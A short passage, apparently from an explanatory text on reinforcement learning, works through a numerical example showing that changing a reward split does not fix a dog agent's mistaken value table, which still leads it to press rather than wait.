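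Changing the reward doesn't correct a false belief, though. Suppose half the reward depends on the reading and half on the weather. On a low reading, waiting is worth 4.03 and pressing 2.80, so a well-informed dog waits. A dog with Ashton's value table and a pressed share of 0.4 would value pressing at 4.26, so it would press.
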